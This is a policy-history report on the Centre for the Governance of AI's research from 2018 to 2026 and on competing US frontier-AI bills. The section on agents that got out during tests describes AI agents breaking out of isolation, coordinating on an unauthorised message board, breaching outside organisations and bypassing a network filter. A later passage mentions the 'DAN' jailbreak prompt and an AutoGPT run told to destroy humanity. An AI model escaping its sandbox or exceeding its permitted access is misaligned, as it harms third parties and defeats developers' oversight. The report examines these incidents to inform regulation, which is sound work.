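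In the autumn of 2026, Congress was still debating whether to let the government block unsafe AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the House's FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would grant a similar power, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note dated 5 November, describes it as one of several competing proposals, none of which had become law.

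A licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, but Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster. A disaster would mean over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, which would presumably rule out a repeat of June. Independent evaluators would examine the developers and report any such risk within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

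An inconclusive assessment leads to restrictions under the white paper's protocol but would lead to release under Anthropic's draft, because a government that was unsure would have no case to bring before the judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### How much of this goes back to GovAI

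The best-documented connection is in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and convened a group of academics to work out a policy. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) lists Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the white paper's lead author, among the reviewers of its draft report. SB 53, which became law, was an attempt to implement that report's recommendations, according to an official analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anderljung was one of many reviewers, and the list does not show what he proposed or whether the group accepted it.

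Anderljung had a more direct role in the EU code of practice. He was a vice-chair of the working group on how companies govern risk internally, and the published code lists him among its chairs and vice-chairs. The code came after lawmakers had settled the Act and its threshold. Jade Leung, who managed projects at GovAI in 2018 and was one of the white paper's six lead authors, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. She may have brought ideas from the paper with her, but her move doesn't establish that the institute took its design from it.

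The only evidence that the white paper influenced the 2023 US order is their similarity. The order used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, and came soon after the paper, but it doesn't refer to it. The match could also have arisen independently, because anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the existing ones would have looked for a round number just above the largest training runs of the day, and 10^26 was the obvious one.

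The white paper's influence on the company frameworks is even harder to establish. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its 24 authors, so it may have described practices the companies were already developing as much as it prompted new ones.

### Agents that got out during tests

Most of these rules are tied to the release of a model, but several incidents in 2026 happened before release. In July, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find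 out how the evaluation scored them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

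A rule that starts at release does not cover events like these. The American 30-day window opens when a developer is ready to share its model with partners. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, although the code of practice asks its signatories to assess risks during development too. California's SB 53 goes further and requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, though lawyers could argue over whether the agents' message board qualifies. Baker Botts noted that the incidents the laboratories had disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage.

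These incidents support the white paper's argument for starting rules at the development stage. They also show that testing can itself harm outsiders, a reason for requiring a licence to develop that Anderljung and colleagues didn't give. The white paper's first minimum standard would require developers to run more dangerous-capability tests, and the July attack began during one. The paper listed safe testing, for example in a sandbox, among the features evaluations should acquire as the field matures, but didn't include it in the four standards.

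A development licence on the terms sketched in 2023 might therefore have missed these cases. Its main security condition was protection against theft by outsiders, but the laboratories needed to stop an agent from getting out. For that, a regulator would need to inspect the test environment before the test begins. A risk assessment before each training run might have caught the misconfigured evaluations, but only if it had covered evaluations.

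The evidence is limited to a few incidents and comes largely from the companies involved. The damage was small by the standards of any of these laws, and a misconfigured test is an engineering fault that a careful company could fix without a licence. The order of discovery in July is harder to dismiss. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. A duty on OpenAI to report the incident would have produced no report during those four days, because the company did not yet know it had anything to report.

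## What GovAI published from 2018 to 2026

GovAI's focus changed more gradually between its 2018 agenda and its July 2023 white paper than those two documents alone suggest. Around 2019, its researchers began to study how AI developers behave and whom they let use their models, although most of their work was still about states and markets. Detailed proposals for rules on particular models came quickly, in 2023. Work on states and markets continued after that, but less of it was about war and more was about jobs and international institutions.

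### Eight years in one table

In the post announcing GovAI's first annual report, Anderljung described the centre's focus as "the political challenges arising from transformative AI". GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) described the centre's mission as shaping AI's lasting impact by helping key institutions make better decisions.

The table sorts GovAI's headline works by main subject. "States and markets" covers how countries, firms or workers compete, cooperate or share gains. "Developers" covers how AI researchers and companies behave, what they publish and whom they let use their models. "Rules for models" covers tests, thresholds and legal requirements for particular models. Some pieces, such as opinion surveys, fit none of these categories.

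| Year | States and markets | Developers | Rules for models | How full the record is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Attack and defence, China | Malicious use of AI | None | Main works only |
| 2019 | Export controls, sharing of profits, international standards | Whether to publish AI research | None | Full |
| 2020 | Strategic assets, antitrust, conflict | Impact statements, checks on developers' claims | None, but advice on planned EU rules for AI systems | Full |
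| 2021 | Great powers, atomic control after 1945, economic growth | Impact statements | None, but a survey of US legal powers | Full |
| 2022 | Spread of EU rules to other markets | Controlled access to models | None known | Incomplete |
| 2023 | International institutions, jobs, China | Open release, audits, pauses | July white paper, EU risk management | Runs to March 2024, mostly titles |
| 2024 | Jobs, sharing of benefits, AI summits | Company safety frameworks | Safety cases, thresholds | Repeats some 2023 entries |
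| 2025 | Jobs, data centres, export promotion | Outside reviews, competitors' releases | Biological risk, modified models | Full |
| 2026 | Military use of AI, innovation | Audits, competitors' models | Capability thresholds | Plans only |

The table gives subjects instead of publication counts because the annual reports count different things. The 2018 report describes only the biggest pieces. The next three also list work by affiliates, and the 2023 list includes anything GovAI researchers "authored or contributed to". Several papers from early 2024 appear in two successive reports. The 2022 row relies mainly on the index of posts on GovAI's website, which leaves out papers that appeared only elsewhere.

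GovAI also grew from five full-time researchers in 2018 to 17 in 2025, so a subject's share of the total could fall even if the same number of people worked on it.

### Attackers, rivals and windfalls

Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2018 manuscript published in a journal in 2019, is typical of the early programme. Scholars of war had long studied whether a technology favours attackers or defenders, and Garfinkel and Dafoe examined how the answer changes as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high enough.

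A hypothetical example shows why. A program has one flaw, and an attacker and a defender each independently have probability p of finding it. The attack works only if the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has probability p × (1 − p). If both put little effort into searching and p is 0.1, the attack succeeds 9 per cent of the time. This rises to 25 per cent when p is 0.5, then falls back to 9 per cent when p is 0.9, because the defender usually finds the flaw too.

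Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this kind of analysis suited uses of AI that scale up something people already do, such as searching code for flaws. According to GovAI's summary of their related op-ed, such changes are much easier to analyse than fundamentally new capabilities, which were the main subject of the 2023 white paper.

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science plans and linked it to AI inputs such as hardware, data and talented scientists. Ding also built an index to compare countries' AI potential. GovAI's report for 2021 summarises his broader argument about great powers, that a country can overtake the industrial leader through the spread of a general-purpose technology across its economy. If that is right, reaching the frontier first matters less than states in a race tend to believe.

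The Windfall Clause (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and four colleagues, proposed that AI developers promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large part of the world economy. The promise costs a company little while such profits are only a remote possibility, which is a reason to ask for it early. According to GovAI, the proposal inspired the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, to start an initiative on shared prosperity. The table puts the clause under markets because, although it binds developers, it is about who gets the money.

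In 2019 Jade Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued in the magazine War on the Rocks that export controls were a poor tool for technologies like AI and, judging by history, a niche instrument at best. Leung's doctoral thesis that year traced how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured, and drew lessons for AI.

In 2021, political science and international relations was still the largest heading in GovAI's list, with seven of the 24 publications, followed by law and policy with six. The first group included papers on reputation in international crises and on how general-purpose technologies change armies. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe also published a study of the plans between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. They found that radical schemes could win broad support when people faced an existentially dangerous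 technology, but that this support could be tenuous and cynical.

### From publishing research to sharing models

The clearest link between the early and later work is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper by Toby Shevlane and Dafoe presented in February 2020. They applied the question about attackers and defenders to AI laboratories. People in AI had borrowed their views on openness from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that nobody could assume the same for AI research. A company can't patch people's tendency to believe a convincing fake the way it can repair a program in days.

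Others at GovAI turned to the conduct of AI researchers. In 2020 NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work. GovAI staff and outside colleagues wrote a guide to writing these statements. It had more than 14,000 views by the end of the year, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. Another group that included GovAI staff later collected all the statements and published them as a dataset. Also in 2020, OpenAI researchers led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how outsiders could check developers' claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates.

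GovAI began working on law at about the same time. In 2020 it sent the European Commission recommendations on its plans for AI regulation, which appear to be the earliest formal advice on AI legislation in the annual reports. *AI Policy Levers* (October 2021) listed the powers the US government already had over AI research, development and deployment. Fischer, Leung, Anderljung, O'Keefe and four colleagues described each power's legal basis and past uses, and judged how plausibly officials could apply it to AI. Leung, Anderljung and O'Keefe were later among the six lead authors of the white paper.

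By January 2022, the question about publishing research had become one about how to share models. In a post that month, GovAI described the dilemma this posed for laboratories building large models with a broad range of abilities. Shevlane proposed structured access, in which a developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an online service, instead of handing over software that anyone can alter. The developer can then block dangerous uses and still allow safe ones. In April, another post proposed that the National AI Research Resource, a planned US facility for researchers, offer structured access to models as well as data and computing.

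In August 2022 GovAI announced a policy team, saying the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI laboratories should do in the next few years. Leung had acknowledged this gap in 2018.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Anderljung, came out the same month. The Brussels effect is the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU, either because companies find it easier to sell one product everywhere or because other governments copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both kinds of spread were likely for parts of the EU's draft AI Act, especially at large American technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk. The paper gave GovAI a reason to care about the details of one jurisdiction's law.

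In March 2023, four months before the white paper, Anderljung and Julian Hazell published *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They argued that limits on a capability, such as restricting access to a model or filtering its outputs, tend to prevent legitimate use as well as harm. They called this the misuse-use trade-off. They considered such limits justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are insufficient and there is a targeted way to intervene. The white paper set a similar test for licensing.

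GovAI researchers had therefore worked on controlled access, outside checks and government powers well before July 2023. No headline paper in the earlier lists is devoted to dangerous-capability evaluations, compute thresholds or licences to train a model. These three topics came together within a few months in 2023, so the final step was abrupt, though the work leading up to it was gradual.

### Open models, audits and computing power

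GovAI researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 works between January 2023 and March 2024. Judging by their titles, roughly a third of the 37 listed as publications, reports or working papers are about states and markets, and most of the others are about developers, models or the computers that run them.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues continued Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about openness. They accepted that publishing software had historically brought substantial net benefits, but thought the risks of publishing some highly capable models likely to appear soon could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They also looked for other ways to achieve the goals of openness.

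Much of the other work applied methods from older industries to AI companies. Jonas Schuett (who now publishes as Jonas Freund) wrote about the "three lines of defence", a common corporate arrangement in which managers handle risks, a separate team oversees their work and internal auditors check both. Leonie Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment methods that AI companies could adopt from other safety-critical industries.

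Jide Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) applied model testing to the problem of races between developers. If one developer's model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, that developer would pause some of its research and tell the others, who would pause related work too. Everyone would resume only after adequate safeguards were in place. In the two-developer race described earlier, a company that slows down alone loses ground. Under this scheme both would slow down, although each would still have to trust the other's tests.

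GovAI's research on computing power changed its approach to hardware. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check who their largest customers are, much as banks do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues, explained why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it, and very few companies make the chips. This view is more hopeful than Leung, Dafoe and Fischer's 2019 view of export controls, but the two are compatible because chips are physical goods, while most of what makes up AI is not physical. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power.

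Heim and Konstantin Pilz pointed out a limit to these methods. As computing becomes more efficient, more groups can afford to reproduce a given ability. The biggest spenders may still keep their lead, because the same money also buys them more capable systems. A regulator can therefore watch the leaders for new dangers, but it gradually loses control over existing ones.

### Evidence that a model is safe

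In 2024 GovAI researchers turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already require them. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Gaurav Sett and colleagues, explained how AI developers could write safety cases and what still had to happen before anyone could rely on them.

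Another team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a template for the simplest kind, a "cyber inability argument". The developer argues that its model is safe to release because it can't hack well enough to raise the risk significantly. Once a model can, the developer must instead show that its safeguards work, which is much harder.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, examines how specific the law should be. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test for dangerous capabilities. They treated principles and rules as ends of a scale and suggested that regulators choose a point on it for each requirement and adjust that choice over time. This partly answers critics who said in 2023 that nobody could yet write good rules.

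GovAI (2026) reports that by 2025 it had a separate team for threat modelling, which works out how a capability could lead to harm. Luca Righetti's report on AI and bioterrorism considers an AI system that helps people with a bachelor's degree in a science or technical subject plan an attack, and raises the share of them who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Righetti estimated that such a system might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or damage of about $100 billion.

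The expected figure is an average, and the risk is uneven. If the extra 0.85 percentage points account for all 12,000 deaths, most years would have no epidemic of this kind, but an average one would kill about 1.4 million people. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain. Unlike the white paper's release protocol, the method turns a test result into a quantity that a regulator could compare with a limit, though the estimates may still be too uncertain for a legal limit to depend on them.

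In a related study, GovAI researchers and others asked experts when language models would reach certain biological abilities. Models had already passed thresholds that the experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030.

### Jobs, defences and international bodies

GovAI continued to research other subjects alongside model regulation. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists risk management, compute governance and frontier regulation as core research areas. It lists AI agents, economics and international governance among the emerging areas, although international governance had been central in 2018.

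In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, including Heim and Anderljung, argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They proposed helping society avoid harmful uses, defend against them and recover afterwards, with examples from election interference, cyberterrorism and failures to control AI systems. Their proposal developed the white paper's brief remarks on strengthening defences into a programme. The approach resembles the structural argument of 2019, because adaptation changes the conditions in which a technology does harm.

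Economics grew more than any other subject outside regulation. The economist Anton Korinek had been writing on inequality and growth with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz since at least 2021, and in 2023 GovAI hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on labour automation. A 2025 study Manning worked on estimated that 17 per cent of workers' tasks at the average US company are directly exposed to language models, or 47 per cent if firms partly build the models into the software their workers use. Exposure measures what AI could affect, so it doesn't show that anybody will lose a job. Manning also helped run a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work, which found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks.

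International institutions became a prominent topic again in 2023. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify whether countries meet international standards. Other states could refuse to trade certain AI-related goods with countries that failed. This would give the standards agency that Dafoe had favoured in 2018 a way to pressure states that stayed out. Later papers were more cautious, and one from 2024 examined which parts of AI governance need international action at all.

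### What happened to the subjects of 2018

GovAI has largely stopped doing academic research on conflict. The reports for 2020 and 2021 list papers by Dafoe and colleagues that used survey experiments to study threats, provocation and reputation between states. The later lists include no similar papers, and the closest entry is the proceedings of a 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures, steps states take to reduce mistrust. No title listed for 2023 to 2025 mentions nuclear weapons, the subject of Dafoe's main example of a structural risk.

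GovAI's work on China shrank but continued for a while. Ding and Jenny Xiao wrote about Chinese language models in 2023, and others wrote about Chinese firms' evasion of chip controls. Ding became a professor in the United States and later joined GovAI's board. The 2025 list has no paper devoted to China, though GovAI helped organise a discussion that year on whether Britain could mediate between China and the United States.

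GovAI published little on two of the four catastrophes in the 2018 agenda, totalitarianism and value erosion. On totalitarianism, Eoghan Stafford advised the White House in 2023 to test advanced models for their usefulness to autocrats, which turned Dafoe's broad question into a proposal for a model evaluation. On value erosion, Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) discussed how competition could lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen.

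GovAI continued to publish research on races. In 2023 Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Trager built a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance, a trade-off like the one in the 2013 race model. They found that when the developers are alike, making computing more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. In 2025 Sophie Williams and colleagues raised concerns about clauses in company policies that allow a developer to weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a risky model. Some months later, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

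In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe and co-authors, mostly from DeepMind, asked the AI field to build machines that can cooperate with people and with one another. The paper led to a separate foundation with $15 million, so work on cooperation continued mainly outside GovAI. The subject returns in the 2025 list with a 44-author report on the risks of interactions among many AI agents.

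A modified version of the idea behind the Windfall Clause reappeared in 2024, when Manning and Saffron Huang argued for spreading the gains from AI as they arise, rather than redistributing profits afterwards as the clause would have done.

GovAI's plans for 2026 would bring back more of the original programme. They include research on states' use of AI (including military use), society's resilience to harm, and the effects of automating AI research. The centre expected its research team to grow by 25 to 50 per cent during the year, so it could add these subjects without giving up its work on risk management, which was still due for significant investment.

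## What caused the change

GovAI gradually shifted toward studying AI developers over several years, but its detailed rules for particular models came within a few months in 2023. A cause that began in late 2022 could explain the rules, but the shift toward studying developers had already started by then.

The change has five plausible causes: new technology, demand from governments, changes in GovAI's people and organisation, the wishes of its funders, and the practical advantage of regulating something that has an owner. None of them explains it alone. GovAI was already turning toward policy by 2021, and its staff gave reasons at the time. In 2023, new technology meant they had something specific to regulate and a much larger audience. The evidence that funders redirected the work is weak. The influence of AI companies is harder to judge, because OpenAI employed two of the three people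 given the main credit for writing the 2023 paper.

Much of the argument depends on dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Dafoe takes a post at DeepMind and GovAI leaves Oxford |
| 2022 | Anderljung spends much of the year at the UK Cabinet Office |
| August 2022 | GovAI announces a policy team |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
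| 26 April to 8 May 2023 | GovAI surveys experts on what AI laboratories should do |
| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI |
| July 2023 | The white paper on frontier AI comes out |
| October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI safety summit |

### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest explanation is that the technology changed. In 2018 it was unclear what kind of system would be dangerous, so Dafoe wrote about states and competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the danger could be linked to a particular system and company. If ChatGPT caused the change, GovAI's earlier documents should contain little about general-purpose models or government control of the companies that build them.

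The change began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Shevlane's proposal for structured access, the survey of US legal powers and the policy team all came earlier. The list of publications for 2021 also includes two pieces on language models. One tests how well they can sort texts after seeing a few examples, and the other, from GovAI's affiliates, discusses what large models can do and how they might affect society.

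Earlier models are better candidates for the cause. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, and GovAI produced its first work on whether to publish AI research the same year. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service and kept the weights to itself. Structured access turned that arrangement into a general policy. The link between these models and GovAI's shift is an inference from the dates, which fit well.

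The models of 2022 and 2023 mainly added evidence. Anderljung and colleagues gave five examples of AI abilities spreading from one group to another. Two of them, the leak of Meta's LLaMA and Stanford's cheap imitation of ChatGPT, happened in February and March 2023. In an 80,000 Hours interview published just after the white paper, Anderljung illustrated the paper's argument almost entirely with recent events. One was a prompt that told ChatGPT it was "DAN", short for "do anything now", and was free of OpenAI's restrictions. Another was AutoGPT, a program that made GPT-4 break a task into steps and criticise its own plans. Somebody had told a version of it to destroy humanity, and it kept searching for information about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear weapon ever built. Anderljung found such programs unimpressive but expected later ones to work.

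GovAI could have made the same argument in outline a year or two earlier, but with less evidence and fewer readers. ChatGPT did the most to increase the number of readers, and it created an opening for regulation. Anderljung said that AI policy had gone better over the previous six months than he had expected, mainly because the public now believed that AI systems were capable and that nobody understood them well. He also saw a downside, because ChatGPT had persuaded more people to build such systems and he expected Google and Microsoft to compete much harder, which made regulation more urgent.

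### What governments wanted

GovAI may have turned to frontier model regulation because officials were asking about it and the centre wanted its research to be useful. If so, its proposals should have come after officials became interested, and perhaps should have resembled what officials were already considering.

The best evidence predates ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have shaped it, though it may have shaped later accounts. When GovAI announced in 2021 that it was leaving Oxford, a reader asked whether it would continue to study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI said it would. Most of its work so far had been "fairly foundational", but in the past one or two years more of it had offered concrete advice to policymakers. GovAI attributed this to the field maturing, policymakers increasingly wanting to regulate AI, and some of its staff being interested in more practical work. The European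 Commission had published its draft AI Act that April.

Anderljung's time in government is a less certain cause. For much of 2022 he worked on secondment at the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to regulating AI. The experience must have taught him how officials work. It probably didn't give him the central idea of the white paper, because the British government was moving in the other direction. Its March 2023 policy paper called for a "context-based" approach because the risks of AI, it argued, depend mainly on how people use it. Four months later Anderljung and his co-authors argued that rules based on use would miss some of the worst risks. He may have noticed this problem while working in government, but in the interview he didn't mention the secondment when he explained why he had chosen frontier models.

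Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a licensing agency at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, about seven weeks before the white paper. Anderljung and colleagues cite the hearing in a footnote on licensing, along with a similar call from Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. They also cite two opinion polls there. In January 2022, 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and an April survey put support at 70 per cent. The questions may have been worded differently, so support didn't necessarily rise.

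Seven weeks is a short time to write a long paper with 24 authors and hold a workshop on the draft. GovAI had also finished collecting answers to its expert survey eight days before the hearing, and the survey covered most of the safety standards that the white paper recommends. The survey left out licensing, but it was about what laboratories should do, and licences are imposed by governments, so the omission doesn't show that GovAI had no interest in licensing before the hearing. At most, the hearing made licensing a more prominent option.

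Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, gave the fullest account of the demand for policy proposals in his note to GovAI's report on 2023. He wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to the possibility that AI could transform the world, and that leading institutions felt pressure to act but had few concrete proposals to choose from. His three main examples were the British summit and safety institute, the American executive order and the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act. All three came after the white paper, so they can't have caused it, but they explain why people read it and why GovAI then grew.

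Demand from policymakers clearly steered GovAI's work from the summer of 2023. Staff wrote memos for British officials, went on secondment to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and spoke at the summit. Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington, and expert witnesses cited the white paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. The report also describes hiring an economist who studies labour automation as part of an effort to "stay ahead of shifting policy priorities". This shows that GovAI picks some of its subjects by predicting what governments will want, though the report dates from 2024.

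Governments also hired people who had written the proposals. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British body that became the AI Safety Institute, announced that it had recruited Jade Leung. Its advisory board already included Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4. From then on, official demand is hard to separate from GovAI's ideas, since some of the same people were involved in both.

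### Dafoe's departure and the move out of Oxford

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and the centre's status as part of the university depended on his. GovAI chose to become an independent non-profit. Its announcement also explained that the staff had already considered this because a non-profit would involve much less administration, and that most of GovAI's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

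Dafoe was originally going to co-lead the new organisation, but by the end of the year he was its president and Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, was acting director. GovAI also had a Head of Policy, Anderljung, and an advisory board of five: Dafoe, the philosopher Toby Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Cotra worked for GovAI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy. McCauley and Toner sat on OpenAI's board.

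GovAI's turn to policy began before its leadership changed, so the new leadership probably did not cause it. The reply to the reader dates the turn to 2019 or 2020, when Dafoe was in charge, and he was an author of the 2021 survey of US legal powers. Dafoe, who founded the structural approach, took up new subjects after he left. He co-wrote the May 2023 paper on model evaluation for extreme risks, whose lead author, Toby Shevlane, had also gone from GovAI to DeepMind. The paper covered tests for dangerous capabilities, which GovAI proposed making compulsory two months later.

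His departure does seem to have affected which research GovAI stopped doing. He specialised in survey experiments on reputation and threats between states, and these disappeared from GovAI's lists soon after he left. No document describes a decision to drop this research, so it may simply have ended there because he left.

Leaving the university also let GovAI grow faster. Garfinkel wrote at the end of 2021 that independence had made hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes more flexible, and he planned to expand GovAI's field-building and policy development. Anderljung said in 2023 that hiring had become much easier since the move. GovAI took 12 people on its three-month fellowships in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and planned to take 37 in 2024. By May 2024 it had 25 staff. The white paper needed few of them, since only four of its authors gave GovAI as an affiliation, but a team of five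 could hardly have supplied memos, secondments and comments to two governments in the same year.

### Who wrote the 2023 paper

The first page of the white paper lists every author's affiliations. Several have more than one, so the table counts each author once, under an AI company if they worked for one and otherwise under GovAI if they belonged to it.

| Affiliation | Number | Authors (lead authors in italics) |
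|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | *Jade Leung*, *Cullen O'Keefe*, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield (also University of Toronto), Yonadav Shavit (Harvard, a contractor for OpenAI at the time) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | *Joslyn Barnhart*, Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | 1 | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI | 1 | Sara Hooker |
| GovAI | 4 | *Markus Anderljung*, *Anton Korinek*, Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager |
| Other research centres and universities | 9 | *Jess Whittlestone*, Shahar Avin, Justin Bullock, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Ben Chang, Tantum Collins, Tim Fist, Noam Kolt, Divya Siddarth |
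| Akin Gump, a law firm | 2 | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf |

"Frontier AI Regulation" has 24 authors, nine of whom worked for AI companies, including three of the six lead authors. According to the authorship notes, Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe contributed writing and research, the other three leads contributed editing and detailed input, and all six helped set the direction. Dafoe is not an author, but he and Garfinkel are thanked for feedback in the acknowledgements.

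These affiliations raise the suspicion that companies used the paper to get rules that suited them. Licensing tends to protect firms that already have lawyers and money, and limits on publishing powerful models would hurt the open developers who compete with OpenAI and Google.

The issue had come up at GovAI in 2021, when the reader who asked about regulation also pointed out that rules on AI could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner. He asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee would study state control of AI companies, and recommended a comparison of Big Tech's influence on academics with Big Tobacco's. GovAI answered that it hadn't yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but expected to have people withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear one. It also wanted a board on which neither industry, academia nor policy had a majority. Its stated policy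 at the time was to take no money from private companies.

These safeguards cover money and internal decisions, but they don't obviously cover writing a paper about regulation with employees of the companies to be regulated. For that, GovAI relied on disclosure. In their summary for GovAI, Anderljung and colleagues named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as the employers of some co-authors, acknowledged the concern about bias and wrote, "This suspicion is healthy." They asked readers to take little for granted and to disagree in public. The white paper adds that an author's name doesn't imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by an employer. This is more open than many policy papers, but it doesn't show which co-authors wanted which statements included.

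On regulatory capture more broadly, Anderljung accepted in the interview that regulators depend on the industry for expertise and staff, and that a company may push for requirements it can meet more easily than its rivals can. But he thought people exaggerated the danger, because most regulation does some good even when it also helps large firms, and because the public can notice capture and undo it, as happened with some American boards that set electricity prices. He suggested waiting periods between jobs and open rule-making, with lawsuits as a further safeguard because a company would find it harder to capture a whole court system than one regulator.

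Anderljung also thought that the heads of the leading laboratories meant it when they asked for regulation. He based this on "the people that I talk to", which is some evidence that they were sincere, but a sincere leader can still think the most reasonable rules are the ones their own company could meet. He had a more cynical view of companies in general, saying that they usually fight regulation until they expect it to happen and then support it, perhaps because this makes it easier to influence the details. The spring of 2023 would have been a natural time for that switch.

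Several things count against the suspicion. The paper's most important ideas were older than the collaboration, and some of them, such as controlled access to models, came from GovAI. The heaviest duties would fall on the companies that employed the co-authors. The little evidence of disagreement suggests that the group made the paper milder. Anderljung told the interviewer that he was fairly confident in a licensing regime and that other authors, whom he didn't identify, were less sure. In GovAI's survey, respondents from AGI laboratories were less supportive than academics of having to notify the government before deployment, though the sample was too small to be sure. If company employees did change the text, they may well have weakened the enforcement rather than strengthened the barriers to entry.

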